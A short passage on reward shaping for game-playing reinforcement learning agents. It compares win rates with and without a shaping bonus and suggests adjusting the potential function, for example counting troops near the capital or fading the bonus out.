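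Suppose the agents with the bonus win 60% of their games at the earlier point and the agents without it win 40%, but both groups win 75% at the later point. The bonus is worth keeping only if training has to stop early. If the agents with the bonus are behind at the later point, the designer should look at the games they lost. An agent that keeps losing its capital while it gathers land may need a potential that also counts the troops near the capital, or a bonus that fades out.
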